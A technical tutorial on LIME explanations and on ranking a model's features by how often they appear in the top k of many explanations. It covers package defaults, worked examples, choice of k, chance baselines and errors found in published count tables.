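# Ranking a Model's Features by How Often They Appear in the Top k of LIME Explanations

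## What LIME reports for one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for models too complicated for a person to follow directly. LIME outputs a short list of input features, each with a number. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The list shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge about flu and decide whether to trust the model on this patient. LIME only needs to send inputs to the model and read the outputs, so it works on any model, including random forests and neural networks.

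Many people who use LIME want to know what a model relies on overall before they deploy it or choose it over another model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the model had learned a quirk of the dataset. But one explanation only shows that these words mattered for one post. They might matter for nearly every post or for a handful. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can be important near one case and unimportant globally, or the other way round.

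A common way to rank a model's features is to explain many predictions with LIME and count how often each feature appears in the top k. This count can only be as meaningful as the LIME weights behind it, so it matters what those weights measure.

### From a case to a list of weights

A case is one row, document or image whose prediction LIME explains. The procedure below is for tabular data, where each column is a feature, and its defaults come from the documentation of the LIME package for Python.

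1. Draw 5,000 altered copies of the case, with new feature values that follow the distribution of the training data.
2. Query the model on every copy and record the output. For a classifier this is the probability of one chosen class; for a regression model it is the predicted number.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the case.
4. Select K features. The user sets K through the argument `num_features`, which defaults to 10.
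5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs using only those K features, with close copies counting for more. This linear model is the surrogate.
6. Report the surrogate's K coefficients, sorted by absolute size with the largest first.

Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *LIME*, notes that the copies in step 1 scatter around the centre of the training data, not around the case. He considers this a problem, though it makes some copies more likely to get a different prediction from the case, which gives the surrogate something to learn from. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, instead describe the copies as the case plus random noise. The Python package offers a version of this as an option (`sample_around_instance`), but leaves it off by default. The explanation therefore becomes local mostly in step 3.

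To write the fit down, let $x$ be the case, $z$ an altered copy, $f(z)$ the model's output on the copy, and $g(z')$ the surrogate's output on a simplified version $z'$ of the same copy. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the surrogate that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

subject to at most K non-zero coefficients. The squared term is ordinary least squares. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, which equals 1 when the copy is at distance $D=0$ and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks.

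By default, the Python package uses a width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns, so a dataset with 16 columns gets a width of 3. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would be about 3.5, but the code puts the 0.75 outside the root. The code also includes a 2 in the denominator of the kernel, $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. These small differences matter to anyone reimplementing the method, and no deeper theory settles them. Molnar knows of no good way to find the best width and wonders where the 0.75 came from.

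Steps 4 and 5 also differ a little between the paper and the software. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. By default, the package uses forward selection for K up to 6, adding features to the surrogate one at a time. For larger K, it fits all the features once and keeps the K with the highest product of absolute weight and feature value. The rest of the sequence appears in `explain_instance_with_data()`, from a copy of the fitting code in the TensorWatch toolkit. This function fits a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to the chosen features and sorts them by absolute coefficient. With 5,000 copies the penalty is too weak to matter, and Garreau and von Luxburg found the results virtually identical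 to those of ordinary least squares. The function also returns R², which measures local fidelity, or how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs near the case.

A feature that fails the selection in step 4 gets no weight at all. Users can switch selection off to get a weight for every feature, and the package then ignores K.

LIME also has an R version. Its manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2022), describes much the same steps. But the R version by default measures closeness with the Gower distance, a measure for tables that mix numbers and categories, and it requires the user to choose K. The two packages can therefore give different weights for the same model and case.

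How long LIME takes depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbed copies of the input. At that speed, a thousand explanations take less than an hour. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image-recognition network, took them about ten minutes, so a thousand would take about a week.

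### What a weight means under the default bins

By default, the Python package cuts every numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each column and then draws a value inside that bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. It samples each column separately, ignoring any correlation between columns.

The surrogate's input is then a row of ones and zeros. A numeric column gets a 1 if the copy is in the same bin as the case, and a 0 if it is in any of the other three. A categorical column gets a 1 if the copy has the same category as the case. A LIME weight therefore estimates how the prediction differs when the feature is in the case's bin or category rather than another, not how much the prediction changes per extra degree or dollar.

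Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the value that each weight approaches as the number of copies grows. When the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, and each column has $p$ bins, the weight of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid b_j=b_j^{*}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $b_j$ is the copy's bin, $b_j^{*}$ is the case's bin, and the averages run over the copies. The second average includes copies from the case's own bin, and the factor $p/(p-1)$ corrects for exactly that. So the right-hand side equals the model's average output on copies inside the bin minus its average output on copies outside it.

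The default kernel has finite width, but it is wide enough for this to be a fair reading. Under the default bins, $D^2$ is the number of columns on which the copy and the case fall into different bins. A copy that shares no bin with the case has $D^2=d$, so with the default width its closeness weight is $\exp(-1/1.125)\approx 0.41$ however many columns there are, compared with 1 for a copy that matches the case on every column.

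Suppose a model is linear, its output rises by $\lambda$ for each unit of some feature, and the copies in that feature's four bins have average values of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for linear models, the weight is $\lambda$ times the average in the case's bin minus the mean of the other three averages, that is, $\lambda(7-(1+3+5)/3)=4\lambda$ for a case in the top bin. The weight is about $1.3\lambda$ in the third bin, about $-1.3\lambda$ in the second, and $-4\lambda$ in the bottom bin. Although the feature has the same effect everywhere in the model, the sign of its weight depends on which half of the data the case falls in, and the absolute weight is three times larger in the outer bins than in the inner ones. A feature like this will rank higher for cases with extreme values than for cases in the middle.

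The explanation doesn't depend on where a value falls within its bin, so two cases that share a bin on every column get the same explanation, apart from noise from drawing the copies at random.

For text, LIME makes the altered copies by removing random words from the document, and each feature is whether a particular word is present. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and hides some of them, usually by filling them with solid grey, and each feature is whether a particular patch is visible.

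### Reading one explanation

Take the flu example again, and give the model five columns: temperature, sneezing, headache, fatigue and age. The numbers here are invented. For one patient the model outputs a flu probability of 0.83, and LIME with K = 4 returns this:

| Feature | LIME weight |
|---|---|
| temperature above 38.4 °C | +0.31 |
| sneezing = yes | +0.14 |
| fatigue = no | −0.11 |
| headache = yes | +0.06 |

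The first row means that, among the altered copies, those with a temperature in the top quarter had a flu probability about 0.31 higher than those with a lower temperature. Sneezing raised the probability by about 0.14 compared with not sneezing. The absence of fatigue lowered it by 0.11, and the headache raised it by 0.06. Age is missing because the selection step left it out.

The package also returns the surrogate's intercept, say 0.38. Since the case matches itself on every feature, the surrogate's prediction for this patient is the intercept plus all four weights, or 0.78. The model's output was 0.83, so the surrogate is off by 0.05.

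The sign of a weight shows whether the feature counts for or against the class the user asked about. If the user had asked for an explanation of "no flu", every sign in the table would flip, but the absolute values would stay the same. Amparore and colleagues treat the absolute value as the feature's importance in the explanation. By that measure the order is temperature, sneezing, fatigue, headache. Fatigue ranks above headache even though it counts against the prediction.

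### From single explanations to a count

To get from one patient to many, Ribeiro and colleagues collect the explanations in a matrix $W$. It has one row for each of the $n$ cases and one column for each feature, and the entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute LIME weight of feature $j$ in case $i$. Features that LIME did not return for a case get a zero. Here is such a matrix for the patient above and three more, again with invented numbers and K = 4:

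| Patient | Temperature | Sneezing | Headache | Fatigue | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The top-k list of a case is the set of k features with the largest entries in its row. The number k can be smaller than K: LIME returned four features per patient here, but an analyst may decide to look only at the first two. Write $r_{ij}$ for the rank of feature $j$ in case $i$ by absolute weight, with rank 1 for the largest. The occurrence count of feature $j$ is the number of cases in which it makes the top-k list:

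$$C_j(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_{ij}\le k\bigr],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

With k = 1, temperature and sneezing each have a count of 2 and every other feature has 0. With k = 2, sneezing and fatigue each have 3 and temperature has 2. Fatigue is never the top feature but comes second for three of the four patients, so raising k from 1 to 2 moves it from a count of 0 to a tie for first.

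When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced $W$, they similarly wanted features that help explain many different cases to score higher. They illustrated this with a toy matrix of ones and zeros, where the column with more ones should score higher. On real explanations, their score adds up the absolute weights, and they use it to pick a few representative cases for a person to read. The occurrence count uses ones and zeros for real explanations too. It sets the k largest entries in each row to 1 and the rest to 0, then adds up each column.

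## Building the count table

A count table lists the features with their occurrence counts, highest first. The loop that builds one is short, but several choices around it change the result. In pseudocode:

```
choose the cases                    # the n rows to explain
choose the class c                  # one class throughout, or each case's predicted class
choose k, and set K >= k

count[j] = 0 for every column j
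for each case x:
    pairs = LIME(model, x, c, K)    # (column index, weight)
    save x, c and pairs
    sort pairs by absolute weight, largest first
    for each column j in the first k pairs:
        count[j] = count[j] + 1

check that the counts add up to n * k
rate[j] = count[j] / n
sort the columns by count
```

Every column's count starts at zero, so a column that LIME never returns still appears in the final table. Saving the weights is worth the disk space because the LIME runs take nearly all the computing time. The analyst can then recount for another k, or for a subset of the cases, in seconds.

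In the Python version of LIME, `explain_instance()` explains one case, and `as_map()` returns the column indices and weights, sorted by absolute weight. In the R version by Hvitfeldt and colleagues, `explain()` returns a data frame whose columns include `case`, `label`, `feature` and `feature_weight`. These columns are enough to produce the same count.

### An example with ten cases

Suppose a model has five features, A to E, and LIME explains ten cases. In six of them A has the largest weight, and in the other four D does. These are the absolute weights, which are invented:

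| Number of cases | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

With k = 2, the top-k list is A and B for each of the six cases, and D and B for each of the four. That gives this count table:

| Feature | Occurrence count (k = 2) | Occurrence rate | First-place count |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| A | 6 | 60% | 6 |
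| D | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0% | 0 |

B has the highest count, though it never has the largest weight in a case. C and E both have a count of zero, even though C's weight is ten times E's in every case. D's weight of 0.90 adds one appearance per case, the same as B's weight of 0.15. Another value of k would rank the features differently.

### Which cases to explain

A second set of ten cases for the same model has three of the kind where A leads and seven of the kind where D leads. A's first-place count falls from 6 to 3 and D's rises from 4 to 7, so the two swap places. They also swap at k = 2, where the order becomes B, D, A. The explanation of each kind of case is unchanged, so the rankings differ only because the mix of cases does.

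This holds for any way of dividing the cases into groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ cases, and feature $j$ has an occurrence rate of $R_{j,g}(k)$ within that group, then

$$\frac{C_j(k)}{n}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,R_{j,g}(k).$$

The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases. In the example, A has more first places than D whenever A leads in more than half of the cases.

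The analyst first has to decide which population the table should describe, such as the loan applications a bank expects to receive next year. If the test set resembles that population and LIME runs fast enough, the simplest option is to explain every case in it. Otherwise, a random sample will do. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* averaged LIME weights over 50 random cases. The number of cases needed depends on how much random variation in the counts the analyst can accept.

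Some analysts balance the classes. *Evaluation of Malware Classification Models for Heterogeneous Data* describes a LIME analysis of 300 test examples, 150 from each class. Balancing gives a rare class enough cases, but the overall rates then apply to a mix of files that is half malicious. The formula above can correct for this. If a feature is in the top-k list for 80% of malicious files and 20% of harmless ones, its rate in the balanced sample is 50%. If only 5% of files in practice are malicious, its overall rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%.

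A random sample is also safer than a set of cases picked for variety. Submodular pick, Ribeiro and colleagues' method for choosing representative cases, looks for a small set of explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. The malware study skipped this step because a random subset gave almost the same results. The results won't always be so close, because submodular pick favours cases that add something new. In the example above, with K = 2 and room for two cases, it would choose one where A leads and one where D leads. A count over those two cases would put A and D level, although A leads in six of the ten. Submodular pick is useful for finding cases to read, but its picks are a poor basis for estimating how common a feature is.

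Cases that the model got wrong also belong in a table about what the model relies on, because the model made those predictions too. Dropping them can also distort comparisons between models. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, used LIME on fifty cases for each of four models that predict whether it will rain the next day. The decision tree got 12 of the fifty wrong, the random forest 9, the logistic regression 8, and XGBoost, a model built from many small trees, 4. Without the errors, the decision tree's table would cover 38 cases and XGBoost's would cover 46. Part of any difference between the two tables would then come from the cases rather than the models.

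A separate table for the errors can still be useful, though with only four errors there is little to count. A column that is in the top-k list for most of the errors but few of the correct predictions is a good place to start looking for the cause.

### Which class to explain

For a model with two classes, the choice of which class to explain doesn't affect the counts, because switching to the other class only flips the signs of the weights.

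With three or more classes, it matters which class is explained. For example, a model that distinguishes flu, colds and hay fever might predict hay fever for a patient. Temperature may have the largest weight in the explanation for the flu class, while itchy eyes have the largest weight in the explanation for hay fever. Both explanations can be right because they are about different outputs of the model.

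If the analyst explains the flu class for every patient, the table shows which features move the flu probability, even among patients whose flu probability was always low. Explaining each patient's predicted class instead shows which features mattered for the model's actual predictions, but it mixes the classes in proportion to how often the model predicts them. If 70% of the predictions are colds, the table mostly shows which features mattered for predicting colds.

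Building a separate table for each class avoids mixing counts across classes. *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) includes separate global LIME summaries for three cancer classes, although these are based on a selected subset of explanations rather than on counts. An analyst who splits cases by predicted class should divide each table's counts by the number of cases in that table and print that number beside the table, because a rate of 75% is much less reliable for a class with 12 cases than for one with 1,200.

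The Python package defaults to `labels=(1,)`, so LIME explains the class with index 1 for every case, whatever the model predicted. With this default, the count table for a ten-class model covers only one class. Setting `top_labels=1` makes LIME explain the predicted class instead. In the R version, the user must supply either `labels` or `n_labels` for classifiers. If `n_labels` is above 1, each case produces several explanations, and the analyst has to count them separately for each label.

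### From weights to a top-k list

LIME must return at least k features per case, or the top-k lists will be too short. Setting K equal to k meets that condition, but when K is small, LIME may not return the features with the largest weights.

The reason is forward selection, the Python package's default for K up to 6, which at each step picks the feature that most improves the fit. The package draws each column separately, so the columns are nearly uncorrelated in the altered copies. If the copies count about equally, adding feature $j$ then explains roughly this much of the variance in the model's output:

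$$\beta_j^2\,q_j(1-q_j),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight and $q_j$ is the share of copies that match the case on that feature. A numeric column with quartile bins matches in about a quarter of the copies. A categorical column for which the case has a rare value might match in only 2%.

Suppose the rare category has a weight of 0.30 and the numeric column a weight of 0.15. The category explains about 0.0018 of variance (0.30² × 0.02 × 0.98) and the numeric column about 0.0042 (0.15² × 0.25 × 0.75). Forward selection therefore picks the numeric column first, although its weight is half as large, and with K = 1 it would always leave the category out.

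When K is above 6, the package instead selects features by the product of absolute weight and feature value, which avoids this problem. Under the default bins, the case has a value of 1 on every feature, so that product is just the absolute weight. An analyst who wants the k largest weights can therefore request at least seven features, even if k is 2, or turn selection off with `feature_selection='none'`.

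*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) mentions two alternatives to ordering features by absolute weight. One multiplies each coefficient by the feature's observed value, and the other uses the order in which features enter the lasso path as its penalty shrinks. Under the default bins, the product in the first method is the weight with its sign, so ranking from highest to lowest would push features that count against the prediction to the bottom. For the first flu patient in the previous section, the absence of fatigue, at −0.11, would drop from third place to last. Counting by absolute weight treats evidence for and against the prediction alike, but an analyst who cares about direction can keep the signs and split each count into positive and negative appearances.

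Exact ties between fitted weights are rare, but LIME's charts print weights to two decimals, so copying numbers from the charts creates ties that the full weights don't have. When two features tie for the last place on a list, always choosing the one that comes first in the dataset would inflate its count. Choosing at random avoids this, and so does giving each feature half an appearance, which also keeps the total at n × k.

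If the model gives the same output for every altered copy of a case, all the weights are zero apart from rounding error, but the software still returns K features in an arbitrary order. These features shouldn't count as appearances. The analyst can leave the list short and report how many cases this affected.

Two features can also tie in the finished table. It is best to print them with the same rank, because ranking them alphabetically would suggest a difference that isn't there.

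### Counting columns instead of printed labels

The Python package returns an explanation in two forms. `as_map()` gives column indices, and `as_list()` gives readable labels, such as "humidity above 70" or "humidity below 40". Counting the labels is an easy mistake that splits one column into as many as four rows.

Take 100 cases with quartile bins at 40, 57 and 70 for humidity, and suppose that humidity makes the top-k list whenever it is in the lowest or highest bin. The column "rained today" makes the list in 45 cases, always with the value "no". Counted both ways, the numbers come out like this:

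| Counting by column | Count | Counting by printed label | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| humidity | 50 | rained today = no | 45 |
| rained today | 45 | humidity above 70 | 25 |
| | | humidity below 40 | 25 |

Humidity ranks first when counted by column, but well behind when counted by label. The distortion from counting by label always works against numeric columns. Each quartile bin holds about a quarter of the cases, so a label for a numeric column can't appear in much more than 25% of them, even if that column has the largest weight every time. A label like "rained today = no" can appear in every dry-day case.

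The package's submodular pick routine builds a weight matrix with one column per printed label, so counting the non-zero entries in each column gives counts split by label. The routine also stores the explanations, and `as_map()` works on them. In R, the analyst should count the `feature` column and use `feature_desc`, the readable description, only for display.

Merging the bins also makes the table less dependent on how the analyst draws them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens to the ranking when an age feature becomes a set of ranges. In every condition, the top-1, top-3 and top-5 lists had a median overlap of 1.00 with the originals, meaning that the typical list didn't change. Age's own rank in LIME's explanations was less stable, and in one condition it moved by at least one place in 62% of cases. So the count for a feature that often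 sits at the edge of the top-k list can still depend on the bins.

Counts by label are useful for finding which ranges of a column matter. The fair denominator is then the number of cases in each range. For example, "Humidity above 70" appeared in all 25 cases in its range, a rate of 100%.

One-hot encoding causes a similar split. It turns a column such as wind direction into a yes-or-no column for each direction. If the analyst gives LIME those columns, LIME ranks each one separately. To prevent this, the analyst can give LIME the original column, declare it categorical, and do the encoding inside the prediction function.

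For text, the analyst has to count words rather than indices, because the Python package numbers the words of each document separately. Index 3 may be "Host" in one post and "church" in another. For images, the indices refer to patches of a single image, so patch 3 in one image is unrelated to patch 3 in another. Counting across images only makes sense after someone has matched the patches to shared concepts, such as "sky" or "snow".

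### Two sums to check

Each case fills k places on a top-k list, and exactly one of them is first place. For a complete table,

$$\sum_j C_j(k)=nk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j C_j(1)=n.$$

In the ten-case example, the top-k counts add up to 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, which is 10 × 2, and the first-place counts add up to 6 + 4 = 10. If some lists are shorter than k, because a document has too few words or the analyst left out zero weights, the top-k counts should add up to the total length of the lists. When a table shows only some of the features, its sums can be lower than these totals but not higher.

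The rain study by Dieber and Kirrane is an early published count table and a good one to practise on. They trained their four models on 16 columns of Australian weather data and asked LIME for five features per case, so K and k are both 5. For the three features they considered most relevant, they reported how often each one appeared and how often it came first:

| Feature | Decision tree: count / first | Random forest: count / first | Logistic regression: count / first | XGBoost: count / first |
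|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity at 3 pm | 50 / 42 | 42 / 21 | 50 / 50 | 42 / 38 |
| Pressure at 9 am | 50 / 4 | 37 / 2 | 20 / 0 | 48 / 5 |
| Wind gust speed | 50 / 4 | 29 / 4 | 44 / 11 | 34 / 4 |

The text gives a total of 200 feature counts per model, but fifty cases with five features each make 250. The 200 may have come from the number of explanations, since four models with fifty cases each give 200 explanations. The table's counts are consistent with 250. The three it reports add up to 150 for the decision tree and less for the other models, which leaves at least 100 counts for the remaining 13 columns.

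The first places add up to 50 for the decision tree, 27 for the random forest and 47 for XGBoost, all of which are possible with fifty cases. For the logistic regression they add up to 61, which is impossible unless features tied for first place 11 times, and Dieber and Kirrane mention no ties. Either humidity's 50 or wind gust speed's 11 must be wrong. They repeat in the text that humidity came first in all fifty cases, which supports the 50. But in their example explanation for the logistic regression, wind gust speed comes first and humidity second. If that example is one of the fifty cases, humidity can't have come first in all of them. If the 11 is right, humidity came first at most 39 times.

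The text and the table also differ on the counts for XGBoost. The text gives humidity a count of 48, while the table lists 42 for humidity and 48 for pressure. The table is probably right, because the text also ranks humidity second to pressure for this model.

The table lists the same three features for every model and leaves out rainfall, an omission that neither sum can reveal and that matters for the random forest. According to the text, rainfall came first in 22 of that model's cases and second in 11, so it appeared at least 33 times. That is more than wind gust speed's 29, and rainfall's 22 first places beat humidity's 21. A reader who looks only at the table would mistake humidity for the random forest's most frequent top feature. Printing all 16 columns for each model would have prevented this.

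Dieber and Kirrane's main finding, that afternoon humidity matters a great deal to these models, doesn't depend on the doubtful numbers. Humidity appears in at least 42 of the 50 explanations for every model, and it ranks first far more often than any other feature for the decision tree and XGBoost. Smaller comparisons, such as how often wind gust speed ranks first for the logistic regression, are less reliable.

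The errors probably came from copying by hand. Dieber and Kirrane describe spending hours pasting LIME output from a notebook into Excel. A loop like the one at the start of this section avoids both that work and the copying mistakes. Anyone who wants to quote their counts should first check a later published version for corrections, or recompute them from the notebook in the replication repository, *Why Model Why*.

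## Choosing k

The value of k sets how far down an explanation a feature can be and still add to its count. At k = 1, a feature scores only when it has the largest absolute weight in a case. At k = d, where d is the number of features, every feature is on every list, so every count equals n and no ranking is left. These are the counts for the ten-case example at each possible k:

| Feature | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
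|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The LIME weights are the same in every column of the table, but the ranking changes with k. A leads at k = 1 and B leads at k = 2. At k = 3, C goes from a count of zero to a tie with B for first place, and D, second at k = 1, is fourth. At k = 4, every feature except E is tied for first.

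Any choice of k implies a judgment about how much each rank should count, because a feature gets one point for appearing anywhere in the top k and none otherwise. With k = 2, the features ranked first and second get one point each, and all the others get none, even the one ranked third. LIME's output doesn't show whether this is the right way to weight the ranks. The number of features that matter can also differ between cases, so a k that suits one case may be too large for another.

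The purpose of the table can narrow the choice. To find which feature most often dominates a prediction, the analyst should set k to 1. If doctors will see five features per patient on a screen and the hospital wants to know which ones they will see most, k should be 5. Either way, the analyst should fix k before looking at the counts, because in the example, an analyst who picked k afterwards could put either A or B at the top.

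### Comparing features at every k

A plot of $C_j(k)$ against k, with one line per feature, shows how much the choice of k affects the ranking. The height of a line at k, divided by n, is the share of cases in which the feature ranks k-th or better. Every line reaches n when k = d. A line rises early if its feature usually ranks near the top. If two lines cross, the order of their features depends on k.

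If one feature's line is never below another's, the first feature ranks at least as high for every k. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. In the example, an analyst can report a partial ranking that no choice of k would reverse: A outranks D, B outranks C, and E is last. The analyst can add that the order of A and B depends on k, because their lines cross between k = 1 and k = 2.

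The plot needs the rank of every feature in every case, so the analyst has to turn off LIME's feature selection. If LIME returns only K features per case, the lines stop at k = K. With dozens of features, a plot of all the lines is hard to read, so the analyst can draw just the top ten or so and print the counts at three values of k, such as 1, 3 and 5. The analyst shouldn't give much weight to a crossing that depends on one or two cases, because a feature ranked near k can move on or off the list when LIME runs again with another random seed.

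### Places filled by irrelevant features

A top-k list has k places even if the model uses fewer than k features. Suppose a model uses only three of its 20 features. With k = 10, those three take three places in each case, and seven of the 17 unused features fill the rest. The unused features have true weights of zero, but LIME estimates weights from a finite number of random copies, so the estimates land slightly above or below zero and some are larger than others. If all 17 are equally likely to get in, each appears in about 410 of every 1,000 cases, whereas with k = 3 none of them would appear.

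More generally, if $s$ features matter and always make the list, each of the others has an expected occurrence rate of

$$\frac{k-s}{d-s}.$$

Nobody knows $s$ in advance, but a simpler baseline doesn't depend on it. If LIME ranked the features at random, each would appear in the top k in k/d of the cases. That is also the average rate in any complete table, because the counts add up to nk. In the example with 20 features, the baseline is 50%, and the inert features fall a little below it because the three real ones take more than an equal share of the places.

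Printing the baseline rate, k/d, next to the table helps readers see that 41% is below the baseline of 50% when k is 10 and d is 20. A large k also limits how far a feature can exceed the baseline. With d still at 20, a feature that appears in every case has only twice the baseline rate at k = 10, but more than six times the baseline rate at k = 3.

The rain study by Dieber and Kirrane had 16 columns and k = 5, which gives a baseline of 31%, or about 16 appearances in 50 cases. Humidity's counts of 42 to 50 are far above that. Morning pressure appeared 20 times for the logistic regression, so close to 16 that the count alone is weak evidence that the model uses it.

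The baseline is approximate for features that have the same value in most rows. The random error in a LIME weight is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is again the share of copies that match the case on that feature (about 0.25 for a numeric column with quartile bins). For a yes-or-no column with the same answer in 98% of rows, $q$ is 0.98 or 0.02, and the error is about three times as large as for the numeric column. If one of the 17 inert features were such a column and the other 16 were numeric, it would reach the top ten in nearly 80% of cases rather than 41%. When k is large, a high count for a column that almost never varies is therefore worth checking.

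A small k prevents the places from outnumbering the real features, but it doesn't guarantee that the real features get them. *Hide&Seek* (2026) tested LIME with lists of three, four and five features on synthetic datasets, where the features that determine the right answer are known. In the two datasets below, only three features matter for some of the rows, so a list of five has to include at least two irrelevant ones there. The figures are medians over 20 experiments:

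| List length | Dataset Syn4: relevant features found | Dataset Syn4: share of list irrelevant | Dataset Syn5: relevant features found | Dataset Syn5: share of list irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 41% | 51% |
| 5 | 54% | 51% | 50% | 54% |

Cutting the list from five features to three barely changed the share of irrelevant features in LIME's explanations, so excess length was probably not the main reason they appeared. LIME also found far fewer of the relevant features. For SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, the irrelevant share fell from 38% to between 32% and 34%. Some of the irrelevant features LIME listed may not be LIME's mistakes, since a trained model can rely on features that have no bearing on the right answer. Either way, for these datasets a LIME count at k = 3 would include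 about the same share of irrelevant features as a count at k = 5.

### Longer lists agree more by chance

Analysts sometimes look for a k at which the lists are stable, meaning that they change little when the model or data changes. This test favours large k because longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of k features out of d have $k^2/d$ features in common on average, so the expected overlap is k/d of the list, rising to the whole list at k = d.

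*Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (Shin, Aleithan and colleagues, 2021) shows this effect in models that predict which files of a program contain bugs, using data from 32 releases of nine Java projects. Files with bugs are rare, so developers often resample the training data to balance the classes. Shin and colleagues trained models with and without resampling, used LIME on files that both models predicted to be buggy, and measured how much the two models' lists of top features overlapped. They averaged the results over six types of model and five resampling methods.

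With lists of 5 features, about 48% of the features differed between the two explanations. This fell to 43%, 39% and 29% with lists of 8, 10 and 15. Shin and colleagues say it is natural for longer lists to match more, but they don't subtract the matches expected by chance. Those can be estimated because their models used between 22 and 27 features after they removed redundant ones. The table below assumes 24 features. Its last column gives the overlap beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0 means no more overlap than random lists would have and 1 means identical lists.

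| List length | Share that differed | Share expected to differ by chance | Overlap beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 79% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 43% | 67% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 39% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 15 | 29% | 38% | 0.23 |

Going from 5 to 15 features reduces the share that differs by 19 percentage points, but for random lists it would fall by about 42 points. This drop is therefore not evidence that longer lists are more reliable, and the overlap beyond chance gets smaller. That holds for any total number of features between 22 and 27.

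Shin and colleagues also measured the average difference in a feature's rank between the two lists. It rises from 2.9 places for lists of five to 6.8 places for lists of 15, which makes longer lists look less stable. But a feature missing from one list counts as a difference of the full list length, so the scale grows with the list. As a fraction of list length, the average difference falls from 0.58 to 0.45. The same experiment can therefore make a large k look more or less stable, depending on the measure and on whether the analyst adjusts for list length.

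Shin and colleagues conclude that LIME is unreliable for this purpose. Their comparison can't fully establish that, because a model trained on resampled data is a different model and may really use different features. Still, in their results, the list of top features can change a lot after a routine change in training, whichever k the analyst uses.

### Features requested and features counted

The number of features that LIME returns, K, can change the count table even when k stays the same. LIME selects K features before it fits the final weights, so asking for five features can give a different five than asking for all of them and keeping the five with the largest weights.

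The Python package switches from forward selection to `highest_weights` when K is above 6, as shown in its source file `lime_base.py`, which uithub reproduces as text. Hvitfeldt and colleagues document the same threshold for the R version.

Forward selection can pass over a column that almost never varies, even when that column has the largest weight. Suppose it picks five numeric columns ahead of such a column in all n cases. The column then has a count of 0 with K = 5 and a count of n with selection turned off, although k is 5 both times.

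Forward selection never removes a feature it has added, so for the same set of altered copies, the features LIME returns for K = 6 include all those it returns for K = 5. This is not guaranteed between K = 6 and K = 7, because the selection method changes. Setting K equal to k and raising both from 5 to 8 therefore mixes the effect of a longer list with the effect of a different selection method. Varying only k, with K fixed or selection turned off, avoids this.

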